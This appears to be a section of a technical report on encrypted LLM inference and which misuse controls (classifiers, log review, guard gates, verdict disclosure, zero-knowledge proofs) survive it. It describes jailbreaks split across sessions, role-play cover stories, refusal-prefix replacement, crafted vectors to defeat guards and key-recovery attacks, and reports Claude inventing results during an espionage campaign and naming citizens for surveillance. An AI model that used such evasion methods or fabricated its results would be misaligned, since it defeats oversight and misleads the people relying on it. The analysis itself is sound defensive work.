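Classifiers judge one exchange at a time, and some misuse is visible only across many. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and two types of missile, and split the work across sessions so that none revealed the purpose. A Russian procurement manager asked for supplier lists, price quotes and tender documents, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the fraud was not visible in any single exchange.

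Investigators find such cases partly by searching stored activity. In one search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful ends.

A provider of encrypted inference could keep logs, but they would contain only ciphertexts, which nobody could search. Belfort puts the traffic for a Bel-0 request with a 100-token answer at about 1.4 megabytes, so a million such requests would fit in about 1.4 terabytes. The provider could decrypt them only with the user's secret key, which the police might find on a seized device. Under multiparty computation, servers that had kept their shares could pool them to recover the content. Stored ciphertexts might therefore help to convict someone who is already a suspect, but they can't help the police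 identify suspects.

**Linking accounts.** People who misuse a model often have several accounts, and the text they write can link those accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. His program always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, a pattern that investigators can look for in any account. Three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but their staff repeatedly named their employers, jobs and locations in the chats. OpenAI matched a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account with posts by six accounts on X (Help Net Security, *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, 2026). If the ChatGPT account had been encrypted, OpenAI would have had nothing to compare with the public posts.

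**Human review.** Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messaging app Signal, says the usual procedure is to score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers. He criticises the practice in an interview that Constantin (2026) summarises in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*. Constantin adds that her outlet, TNW, reported in September 2026 that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. According to Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals*, OpenAI combines automated tools with human reviewers and had by then disrupted over 40 malicious networks.

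Providers need human reviewers because software often can't determine what a user intends. Anthropic's biological classifier let two researchers work on venoms and toxins largely unhindered, as designed, since the same molecules might become painkillers or poisons. Investigators were worried because both projects belonged to state research programmes and one researcher had told Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Reviewers can't make such a judgement about an encrypted conversation unless the user chooses to show it to them, perhaps to appeal against a ban.

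Anthropic passes some findings to governments and warns victims. In cases linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, it contacted victims to help them repair the damage. With encrypted inference, a provider could still give the police an account's payment details, network addresses and request times if asked. But it would seldom know of anything to report on its own initiative, and it could not warn victims named only in the prompts.

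**Reconstructing an incident.** From stored text, a provider can also see how far a project got and how much the model contributed. The Yemeni cell test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. From request times alone, the provider would have learned only that an account was active that day.

Providers use the failures they observe to improve their safeguards. Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes after studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. In a surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for Chinese security officials, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for them to "control". Anthropic is using this failure in training. A provider that served only encrypted requests could learn of such failures only from its own tests and user reports. If it also served the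 same model in plaintext to other customers, it could learn from misuse there, but people with something to hide would tend to choose the encrypted version.

### Which steps needed plaintext in the 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking a password.

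Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The table goes through the main steps.

| Step | Evidence | Was plaintext necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's resistance to taking part | The model's training, which the operators overcame by role-play | No |
| First alarm | The "sustained nature" of the attack; Anthropic names no specific signal | Unclear |
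| Showing that software was sending most requests | Thousands of requests at peak, several per second | No |
| Showing that Claude was analysing stolen data | Much more data going in than text coming out | Partly |
| Distinguishing an attack from a security test | Prompts, commands and results across many tasks | Yes |
| Identifying the targets and the successful intrusions | The same | Yes |
| Notifying the targets | Their names | Yes |
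| Finding the group's other accounts | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Attributing the attack to China | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Banning the accounts | Account records | No |
| Improving the cyber classifiers | Examples of the attack | Yes |

The provider of an encrypted service could still have raised some kind of alarm, because it would have seen the request rate. But many lawful customers run software that sends several requests per second, so the rate alone would have justified only a question to the customer, and the operators already had a cover story to answer it. Comparing the amounts of input and output would have been harder, since an encrypted server that always generates a fixed number of tokens returns the same amount of data each time.

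The investigators also found that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords, but they didn't work. This is important evidence about how dangerous such attacks are, and the investigators could get it only by reading the text.

No known encrypted service could support such a campaign today, because even Bel-0 handles only short texts, and its model is much weaker than Claude. The loss of inspection will matter more if providers become able to serve strong models with long contexts under encryption.

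### How representative the threat reports are

The laboratories choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. It also selected the 832 accounts from all those it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, because it had enough detail on them to study the attackers' techniques. The sample is therefore not representative, although Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that it yielded 13,873 recorded actions.

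The published cases don't show how much misuse the companies miss or how many innocent users they investigate or ban, so no one can calculate what share of misuse the companies need plaintext to discover. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the 2026 report from outside tips, one from a group that researches the Russian mercenary company Wagner and the other from OpenAI. For most of the rest, it mentions only internal detections or investigations, which could have started from text, account data or both.

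Anthropic presents no outside audit of its logs or attributions, and it has a stake in the conclusions. In its chapter on biology, it calls data retention necessary for safe access. The chapter appeared around the time the company gave up its own 30-day retention rule under pressure from customers. Anthropic's longest accusations of copying are against Chinese competitors.

But the cases are probably not invented, because outsiders have confirmed parts of several. Microsoft described the same attacks on hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies. Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, posted text on X that matched Claude's output word for word. Anthropic also found a surveillance product in development that closely resembled one in a leaked brochure that journalists published in 2023.

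Anthropic also describes failures to stop misuse. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned him, the state intelligence service was running the system on its own computers with a local model, so the ban didn't affect it. Access to plaintext gives a provider the chance to detect misuse, but the provider may detect it too late to stop it.

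### Refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so the model still refuses under encryption. Bel-0 almost always outputs the same token as the unencrypted model, so it would probably refuse almost exactly the same prompts.

This gives more protection when users state their aims openly. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian developing malware, but its safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. When Claude refused, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same work.

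Refusals are also easier to defeat when the provider cannot read the requests. One Chinese laboratory sent Claude over twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Such a series of attempts is conspicuous in plaintext. Under encryption, the provider could count the requests but could not tell that they were attempts to extract hidden reasoning.

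Some encrypted designs also give users more control over the model. If the user's device picks each token, the user can replace the beginning of a refusal with "Certainly, here are the steps" and have the model continue from there. A provider can prevent this by picking the tokens on the server, as Bel-0 does. In many systems the device also converts the prompt into vectors before encrypting it, so it could send vectors that don't correspond to any word. An attacker therefore has more inputs to try than with ordinary text, and the server can't easily check for these vectors.

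Encrypted hosting is safer than releasing a model's weights in one respect, because users can't retrain the model to stop refusing. This makes no difference for Bel-0, because anyone can already download Llama 3.1 8B and retrain it.

### Accounts, addresses and traffic

A provider still learns the account, time and size of a request, and how the customer paid. It also learns the network address the request came from, as Belfort acknowledges. It can limit the number of requests, ask for identity documents, and refuse service to particular customers or countries.

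Anthropic already uses account, payment and network information against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It accuses Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges with Claude without permission between May and July 2026. One pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made the traffic appear to come from private homes. These signs would remain visible under encryption, but when Anthropic banned this pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another. Encryption would hide another sign, a fixed instruction in each request that made Claude write out its reasoning.

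Account checks are weakest against stolen credentials. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to an account. His requests were mixed with those of the rightful owners, whose identity and payment details were genuine. A provider that can read the requests can use their content to help separate his from the owners', but without plaintext it would have to rely on addresses and timing.

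Homomorphic encryption could make both tactics harder. A thief who had stolen only an API key couldn't decrypt the answers without the owner's secret key, so he would have to upload his own evaluation keys, and the provider could treat an unexpected new set as a warning. Fake accounts would also require much more data. Bel-0's keys take up 45 gigabytes per set, so separate sets for 29 accounts would total 1.3 terabytes, and sets for 5,000 accounts would total 225 terabytes. Multiparty computation has no comparable obstacle, because a user can split a prompt into shares without first registering a large key.

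The size of a request can reveal roughly how long the prompt is, but a designer can hide this by padding every prompt to the same length. The designer can also hide the length of the answer by having the server always generate the maximum number of tokens. These measures improve privacy but leave the provider with even less evidence of misuse.

A provider's strongest remaining control is choosing whom to serve. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A provider can check a laboratory's identity and purpose before giving it access to an encrypted model, but can't check afterwards whether the laboratory kept to that purpose. An encrypted service open to everybody could also attract the requests that other companies refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that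 threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation.

### Tool calls

Chatbots and agents often use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The model outputs a request for the tool, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. If the model's output is encrypted, the server can't detect a tool request or read it. A website can't answer an encrypted search query either, because it doesn't have the key.

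The user's device therefore has to decrypt the model's tool request first. If the device then carries out the request itself, any website it contacts receives a readable query from the user's address, and the provider sees only a pause followed by another encrypted prompt. If the device instead sends the readable request to a tool on the provider's server, the provider learns the search query or the code to be run, but not the rest of the conversation.

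Data that the server already holds is an exception, because the server can search a small table under encryption the same way it looks up a token's vector. This wouldn't work for the whole web. The server could also run a simple program on encrypted data if every loop and branch were fixed in advance, but a program that contacts another computer has to send its messages to a readable address.

Actions thus remain visible where they take place, though not necessarily to the provider. GTG-1002 ran its tools on its own servers and connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Anthropic could see the commands because Claude wrote them and received the results. If the model had been encrypted, the targets would still have had traces of the intrusion on their networks, but Anthropic would have had no readable record of it.

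Outside evidence can be enough to detect operations carried out in public. An advertising company in France used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, and in September 2025 several of them published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Any researcher following the sites could have noticed. Other projects leave no public trace until they are finished, and some may never leave one. Outsiders would not have seen the design of Mali's surveillance system or the grant application for chikungunya. Anthropic can sometimes stop an influence operation before it has an audience because it sees the planning, which a provider running encrypted inference could not see.

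### The controls compared

In the table, "kept" means that a control works about as well as before, and "weakened" means that it works with less information or only in some designs.

| Control | Used for | Under encrypted inference | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifiers | Blocking | Lost | Nothing, unless the check runs under encryption |
| Answer classifiers | Blocking | Lost | The same |
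| Refusals trained into the model | Blocking | Kept if the server picks the tokens, otherwise weakened | The provider can't see attempts to defeat them |
| Identity and payment checks | Both | Kept | Stolen accounts remain a problem |
| Rate limits | Blocking | Kept | The number of requests |
| Network addresses and timing | Both | Kept | VPNs and proxies can disguise addresses |
| Request and answer length | Both | Weakened | Padding can hide it |
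| Choice of customers | Blocking | Kept | No later check on what they do |
| Search of stored logs | Investigation | Lost | Ciphertexts that only the key or pooled shares can open |
| Linking accounts by content | Investigation | Lost | Links through payments, addresses and timing |
| Human review | Investigation | Lost | Conversations that users choose to disclose |
| Reports to authorities and warnings to victims | Investigation | Weakened | Account details and request times |
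| Reconstruction of an incident | Investigation | Lost | A record of when the account was active |
| Repair of safeguards | Both | Weakened | Internal tests, user reports and plaintext customers |
| Monitoring of tools on the provider's server | Both | Kept | Calls that the user's device has decrypted |
| Monitoring of tools run by the user | Both | Lost | Traces at the website or network that the tool contacts |

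## Running the usage check inside the encrypted computation

A server that can run a language model on a ciphertext can also run a guard classifier on it, since the classifier is also a neural network. The classifier's verdict bit comes out encrypted, and the main design choice is who learns it. With a blind gate, only the user learns the verdict, by getting either the answer or a refusal. With a revealed verdict, the provider gets the bit but none of the text. With user-side reporting, the user's device decrypts the verdict and sends it, or the conversation itself, to the provider.

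Few papers have been published on such checks. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a blind gate for Llama-3-8B, and *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks the tool calls of AI agents. The closest other work classifies different kinds of text, such as spam, or health misinformation in *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval* (2026).

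### The blind gate

Let $b$ be 1 if the guard allows a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The server computes

$$\text{output} = b \cdot \text{answer} + (1-b) \cdot \text{refusal}$$

The server does this for each token, which it holds as an encrypted list with a 1 in that token's vocabulary position and 0s elsewhere. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the answer's token is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the refusal's is (0, 0, 0, 1). The output is the answer's token if $b$ is 1 and the refusal's if $b$ is 0. The server performs the same operations in both cases and can't tell which token it sent.

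CKKS can't compare the guard's score with a threshold exactly, so $b$ is only approximately 0 or 1. If $b$ is 0.97 instead of 1, the user's device decrypts (0.97, 0, 0, 0.03) and picks the largest entry, which is still the right token. An error of the same size does more harm when the guard rejects the prompt. If $b$ is 0.03 instead of 0, the device decrypts (0.03, 0, 0, 0.97) and displays the refusal, but a user who looks at the raw numbers can find the withheld token in the first position. By doing this for every token, the user could recover the whole withheld answer.

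The server can push $b$ closer to 0 or 1 with the polynomial

$$f(b) = 3b^2 - 2b^3$$

One round raises 0.97 to 0.9974, and a second raises it to 0.99998. The same two rounds lower 0.03 to 0.0026 and then to 0.00002. Each round uses two levels. Values near 0.5 move slowly, so 0.51 needs eleven rounds to pass 0.97. Min and colleagues use a more efficient chain of three polynomials, with degrees 15, 27 and 29. The chain should need about 14 of the 17 levels that their ciphertexts have after bootstrapping.

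Because a small remainder always survives, they also add random noise in proportion to $1-b$. In their example, $b$ is 0.01 for a rejected prompt, and the noise turns (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) into (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The refusal still has the largest entry, but a wrong token now has a larger entry than the withheld token, which therefore no longer stands out. For an allowed prompt, $1-b$ is close to zero and the noise almost disappears.

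If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, a user might be able to remove the noise by sending that prompt repeatedly and averaging the outputs, because the server draws new noise each time. With a remainder of 0.01 and noise of about 0.1, a few thousand repetitions would probably be enough. With a remainder of one millionth and the same noise, the user would need a hundred million times as many. The gate's security therefore depends more on the accuracy of the polynomial than on the noise.

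Min and colleagues let the user choose any prompt but assume that the user follows the encryption protocol. A user who broke the protocol could encrypt vectors that match no real text, pushing the guard's score outside the interval in which the polynomials work. If $b$ were 50, the output would be 50 times the answer minus 49 times the refusal, and its largest entry would belong to the answer. *RobPI* (2026) describes a related attack, in which a malicious client alters the output of a private inference protocol designed for semi-honest parties.

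### What the guards catch

Min and colleagues tested three guards on 2,215 jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations designed to get round a model's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. JBShield measures how closely the main model's internal state at the last token resembles the states that harmful prompts and jailbreaks typically produce. GradSafe calculates which weight changes would make the main model more likely to comply, because these changes tend to be similar for unsafe prompts. The server can run all three guards on encrypted values.

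| Guard | Extra GPU memory | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 11.0% | — |
| Llama Guard 3 | 140 GiB | 7.1% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | 5 GiB | 11.0% | 0.06% |
| GradSafe | 110 GiB | 10.8% | 0.17% |

Encryption hardly affected the guards, whose decisions matched those of the unencrypted versions in 99.7 per cent of cases. The guards themselves were weak. Llama Guard cut the success rate of prompts with machine-optimised strings of characters from 13 to 2 per cent, but it had almost no effect on ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. That attack succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time without a guard and 16.2 per cent with Llama Guard. JBShield rejected almost a quarter of the attacks, but apparently only ones that the model would have refused anyway.

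Because the provider never learns the verdicts, a blind gate also does nothing to expose an attacker who keeps refining failed jailbreaks.

### The added cost

A guard can be much smaller than the model it protects. BERT-base is a typical size for a text classifier. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically divides encrypted inference among several GPUs. It runs BERT-base in 17.8 seconds on one RTX 5090 and 8.1 seconds on eight, or in 15.0 seconds on one H100 and 4.94 seconds on eight. Using THOR's algorithm, it takes 24.6 seconds on one A100, 24.5 times faster than the original THOR.

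Such a check would add little to the price of an encrypted answer. Bel-0 takes about 510 GPU-seconds to process a full prompt and generate 100 tokens, so a check that takes 15 seconds on an H100 would add roughly 3 per cent, ignoring the difference between GPUs. At $1.73 per GPU-hour, the check would cost less than one cent. The guard can run on separate GPUs while the model generates, but the server has to hold back the first token until the guard finishes. With eight RTX 5090s, a Bel-0 user would wait 8.1 seconds for the first token instead of 4.8.

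BERT has its own vocabulary, however, so a BERT guard can't reuse a prompt that the device has encrypted for Llama. The device would have to encrypt the text a second time, and a dishonest user could send the guard a harmless prompt while asking the model how to make a nerve agent. A guard with the same vocabulary as the model avoids this, because the server can feed one ciphertext to both. Llama Guard shares Llama's vocabulary, but it is as large as the model. In TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B takes 94.5 seconds to process 128 tokens on one H100, 6.3 times as long as BERT-base. The ratio is similar without encryption. According to Kumar and colleagues, guards based on language models are five to ten times slower than ordinary classifiers.

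Min and colleagues report that their guards add no delay because generating 200 tokens takes longer than any of the checks. This is true only if the user receives the whole answer at the end. It also requires either a second GPU or a packing in which the guard and the model share ciphertexts. Sharing needs no extra ciphertext memory but halves the maximum batch size from sixteen requests to eight.

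The server can't check an answer until the model has produced it, which is why Min and colleagues left out answer checks. The guard also has more text to read than when it checks only the prompt, because standard guard models read the full conversation before giving a verdict, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). Suppose the prompt is 128 tokens long and a guard like BERT checks a 500-token answer every 100 tokens. Such a guard reads text in both directions, so it has to start again at each check. It would read 228, 328, 428, 528 and 628 tokens, a total of 2,140, or about 17 times as many as in the prompt alone. If the time grew in proportion, the checks would take about four minutes on an H100. A single check at the end would be much faster, but the user would have to wait for the complete answer.

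**Checking conversations.** A guard that rereads the whole conversation at every exchange has more to read each time. Over 20 exchanges of 600 tokens each, it reads 126,000 tokens, although the conversation has only 12,000. A guard that reads from left to right could keep a KV cache and read each token once. But at the 17 megabytes per token that Cachemir needs for Llama-3-8B, the cache for this conversation would take up about 200 gigabytes. Min and colleagues leave checks on encrypted conversations to future work, although in their results, attacks spread over several turns are the hardest to stop.

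Some checks need much less computation but capture less of a text's meaning. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes an encrypted spam filter that needs no bootstrapping. It uses FastText, which essentially averages the vectors of the words in a text. A filter like this can detect the vocabulary of spam, but it would have trouble distinguishing a question about treating a poisoning from one about causing it.

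### Revealing the verdict

The user and the provider can split the secret key so that the provider learns the verdict and nothing else. The device holds $s_1$ and the provider holds $s_2$, where $s = s_1 + s_2$, so neither can decrypt alone. To reveal the verdict to the provider, the device computes its part of the decryption with $s_1$, adds noise to hide $s_1$, and sends the result to the provider, which adds its own part. To reveal the answer to the user, the provider sends its part of the decryption to the device. *SONNI* (2025) describes a system in which the client and the model's owner must both take part in decryption in this way. With multiparty computation, the device only has to send the provider its share of the verdict bit.

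A dishonest device could alter its part of the computation to change a "forbidden" result to "allowed". The device therefore has to prove that it decrypted correctly, or the parties need a protocol that is secure against malicious participants.

The provider could cheat too. The device receives a ciphertext that is supposed to contain a verdict, but it can't check what the classifier tested for. A provider could secretly replace the classifier's weights with ones that return "forbidden" whenever a prompt contains a certain journalist's name. The ciphertexts would look the same, and the provider would learn from each alarm which account's user had mentioned the journalist. With a blind gate, the provider could use the same trick for censorship but not surveillance, because it wouldn't learn who had received a refusal.

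An honest verdict reveals little. If a guard raises the alarm for one request in 1,000, each verdict gives the provider, on average,

$$0.001 \log_2 1000 + 0.999 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

A dishonest provider can learn one bit per request by choosing tests that split the possibilities in half. Suppose a user's software sends the same confidential document with every request, as agents often do. The provider could first test whether the document's seventh token is in the upper half of the vocabulary, then narrow the token to a quarter of the vocabulary, and so on. Seventeen requests would identify one token out of 128,000, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072. A passage of 100 tokens would take 1,700 requests.

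If the device also learns each verdict, it can stop cooperating after too many alarms. With a limit of one alarm per 1,000 requests, the same passage would take about 150,000 requests. But the limit would not stop a search for the journalist's name, because few prompts contain it. To rule out such a search, users need evidence of which classifier the server ran.

### Decrypted numbers and the secret key

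CKKS has a further weakness when anyone other than the holder of the key sees decrypted values. As Li and Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021), these values can expose the secret key itself. Decrypting a ciphertext, written here as $(a, c)$ to keep $b$ for the verdict, gives the message plus a small error:

$$a \cdot s + c = m + e$$

An observer who has the ciphertext and the exact value of $m + e$ can solve this equation for $s$.

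Suppose the modulus is 101, the key $s$ is 5, and the ciphertext (8, 2) contains the message 40 with an error of 2. Decryption gives 8 × 5 + 2 = 42. An observer who knows the ciphertext and learns this result can solve $8s + 2 = 42$ to get the key. If the observer learned only the correct message, 40, solving $8s + 2 = 40$ modulo 101 would give the wrong key, 30, so the error protects the key. Real ciphertexts consist of polynomials, but the attack solves the same kind of equation. Li and Micciancio tested it on four widely used open-source libraries and recovered the complete key with high probability in very little computing time.

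The attack isn't a problem when users publish or forward an answer, because the device has already turned the numbers into words. Revealing a verdict is more dangerous, since the provider has the ciphertext and might see 0.9731 instead of 1. The device can round the verdict before sending it. In joint decryption, though, the provider computes the final value itself, so the device has to hide the error in that value another way.

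The standard remedy is noise flooding, in which the device adds fresh noise, much larger than the error, to a decrypted value before anyone else sees it. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) gives a security proof for this method. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline that sets the variance of the noise at $2^\lambda$ times that of the error. At the usual security level of $\lambda = 128$, the standard deviation of the noise is $2^{64}$ times that of the error, and the result loses 64 bits of precision.

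The noise would ruin many numerical results, but a verdict has only two possible values, so the server can scale it up until they can be told apart despite the noise. This requires a larger modulus. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) puts the increase at two or three extra primes. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly fine-tuning models, also limits what it exposes by decrypting only an index and a label, with noise added.

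The noise also has to grow with the number of values the provider sees. Under an older analysis, it must grow in proportion to that number, so a million verdicts would need noise a million times as wide. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) proves that it only needs to grow with the square root of that number, which reduces the factor to 1,000 and saves ten bits of precision.

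These guarantees depend on the server running the computation that the noise was chosen for. OpenFHE, a widely used library, includes noise flooding, but *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers got around the flooding when the parameters were meant for a different computation. A provider that secretly replaced its classifier would create the same mismatch.

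A dishonest provider could also send the device a ciphertext that doesn't contain a verdict. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the key by observing one yes-or-no reaction to each of a series of specially prepared ciphertexts. The attack needs at most two queries per coefficient of the key, or 131,072 queries for polynomials of the size Cachemir uses. A device that decrypts verdicts and sends them back would supply one reaction per request. The attack would therefore take about seven years against someone who made 50 requests a day, but could take less than two weeks against a company that made 10,000 a day under one key. Changing keys often would help, but with Bel-0 each change would take about two hours.

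### A thousand alarms and nothing to read

Even if the cryptography is perfect, the provider still has to decide what to do about an alarm. Suppose a service receives one million requests, ten of them harmful, and the guard catches all ten but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 1,000 of the 1,010 alarms would then be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | 10 | 0 |
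| 999,990 harmless requests | 1,000 | 998,990 |

Ten of the 1,010 alarms, about 1 per cent, are real. If the provider could read the requests, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would find those ten in about 17 hours. The provider sees only the verdict bits, which are the same for all 1,010 alarms, so it cannot tell which are real.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also optimistic. Llama Guard wrongly refused 1.83 per cent of the harmless prompts that Min and colleagues tried. At that rate, it would raise about 18,000 false alarms per million requests. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer, since more than half of their test prompts came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. JBShield would raise about 600 per million, but it stopped none of the successful attacks.

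False alarms do less harm when a blind gate refuses the request than when the provider bans or reports the user. A thousand people are wrongly refused, but most of them can rephrase the question. If the provider acted against everyone the guard flagged, it would wrongly ban or report a hundred people for every one it caught.

Repeated alarms from the same account are better evidence. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 requests each, and all ten harmful ones come from a single account. Innocent accounts will average one false alarm each. If false alarms are independent, about four innocent accounts will have five or more, and almost certainly none will have eight. The guilty account will have at least ten.

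But false alarms aren't independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects. A toxicologist who triggers the guard once will probably trigger it again, and by the end of the month the account will look more suspicious than that of a poisoner who asked twice. The provider could run a second, larger guard on just the 1,010 flagged requests, which would take little compute. This would help to the extent that the second guard makes different mistakes from the first, but both may well flag harmless toxicology questions.

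### Matching known images

Online services have faced a similar problem with child sexual abuse material. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) describes the usual detection method, hash matching. The service computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images, which it can't do if it can't decrypt the image. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States began collecting such fingerprints in the early 2000s and in 2008 adopted PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image.

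In 2021 an academic group and Apple independently proposed protocols that would report images matching a database while keeping the rest private. Apple planned to check photos on the user's phone before they were uploaded to iCloud. Each match would release one share of a key, and Apple would need about 30 matches to reconstruct the key, open the matching photos and have its staff review them. Critics feared that governments would demand that other kinds of content be added to the database. The database would be secret, and Scheffler and Mayer note that users have no easy way to verify what a secret database contains. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

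Apple's scheme was the easier case in several respects. It only checked whether a photo was a copy of a known image that someone had already judged. The result didn't depend on who owned the photo or why. False matches would have been rare and mostly unrelated to one another, so an innocent person was very unlikely to reach 30 matches. A reviewer who opened the photos would have seen any mistakes. The scheme also needed little computation, because a phone can compare fingerprints without running a large language model under encryption.

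No database can list harmful prompts in advance. The application for a grant to make chikungunya spread more easily was a new text, and anyone can reword a prompt so it no longer matches an old one. Whether a request is harmful may also depend on who is asking and what they asked before. A provider could copy Apple's threshold and have each alarm release one share of the user's key, but the toxicologist might reach 30 alarms in a month of legitimate work, and the provider could then read everything encrypted with that key.

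### Reports from the user's device

The remaining option is to leave disclosure to the user. In *Outside Looking In* (2021), Kamara, Knodel and colleagues concluded that, for encrypted messaging, user reports and metadata analysis were the detection methods most likely to preserve privacy and security. They found that other techniques undermined the guarantees of end-to-end encryption.

User reports work in messaging because people who receive abusive messages usually have a reason to report them. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar (2022) explain in *SoK: Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems* how Facebook makes these reports verifiable through message franking. The sender's app computes a fingerprint of the message with a one-time key, encrypts the message together with that key, and sends the ciphertext and fingerprint to Facebook. Facebook signs the fingerprint and passes everything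 on to the recipient. To report the message, the recipient sends back the text, the one-time key, the fingerprint and the signature. Facebook can then check that this is the message it delivered, which prevents the recipient from inventing a message or the sender from denying one.

With a chatbot, the person who holds the key is often the person who wrote the harmful prompt, so the provider can't expect that person to report it. Software on the device could report violations automatically, but users could replace the software. Reporting is more useful after an alarm, when an innocent user may want to show the provider a prompt to get an account unblocked. The device could send a fingerprint with each prompt for the server to sign, as in franking. But the device creates both the fingerprint and the ciphertext, and without a further proof the provider can't tell whether they come from the same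 text. Users would also have to disclose the prompts they had most reason to encrypt, such as those about an illness or a crime.

Checks on the user's side work best when the user wants them. Luo and colleagues built SealCall for companies that want an outside specialist to check what their AI agents are about to do without seeing their data. A controller on the company's side turns the user's task, the proposed tool call and the relevant history into a list of 256 numbers and encrypts it. The specialist's server compares the list with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe calls. The controller decrypts the results and blocks the call if the closest match exceeds a threshold.

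The encrypted comparison takes only 0.176 seconds on one thread of an ordinary processor, because the controller does all the language processing beforehand in plaintext. But the system wrongly blocked 11 per cent of safe calls, even at the setting that gave the best overall balance of errors. A simpler classifier wrongly blocked 9 per cent and ran in 0.043 seconds. Luo and colleagues also wrote 80 scenarios in which the same call was safe or unsafe depending on the user's instructions, with four test cases for each. SealCall didn't get all four cases right in any scenario.

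The specialist's server could also return a false score, since the design assumes semi-honest behaviour. Because the company holds the secret key and decides whether each call goes ahead, the check can't stop the company from misusing its own agent.

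## Proving compliance with zero-knowledge proofs

The user's device holds the prompt in plaintext, so it can run a guard classifier at ordinary speed and prove the result to the provider. This takes the check out of the encrypted computation. The provider can also prove that it ran the agreed model and check. Both kinds of proof are called verifiable AI, but they protect different people.

### What each side can prove

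Let $c$ be the ciphertext that the device sends and $C$ a classifier that returns 1 for an allowed text. The user proves knowledge of a prompt $m$ and secret values $r$ such that

$$c = \text{Enc}(m; r) \quad\text{and}\quad C(m) = 1$$

The provider has $c$ and $C$ but neither $m$ nor $r$. Under CKKS, $r$ consists of the secret key and the small random errors.

For the provider's proof, let $W$ be the weights of the model and the classifier, and $K$ a published commitment, a short value that fixes $W$ without revealing it. $F_W$ is the whole computation, including the blind gate if there is one, and $c'$ is the encrypted result. The provider proves that it knows weights $W$ such that

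$$K = \text{Com}(W) \quad\text{and}\quad c' = \text{Eval}(F_W, c)$$

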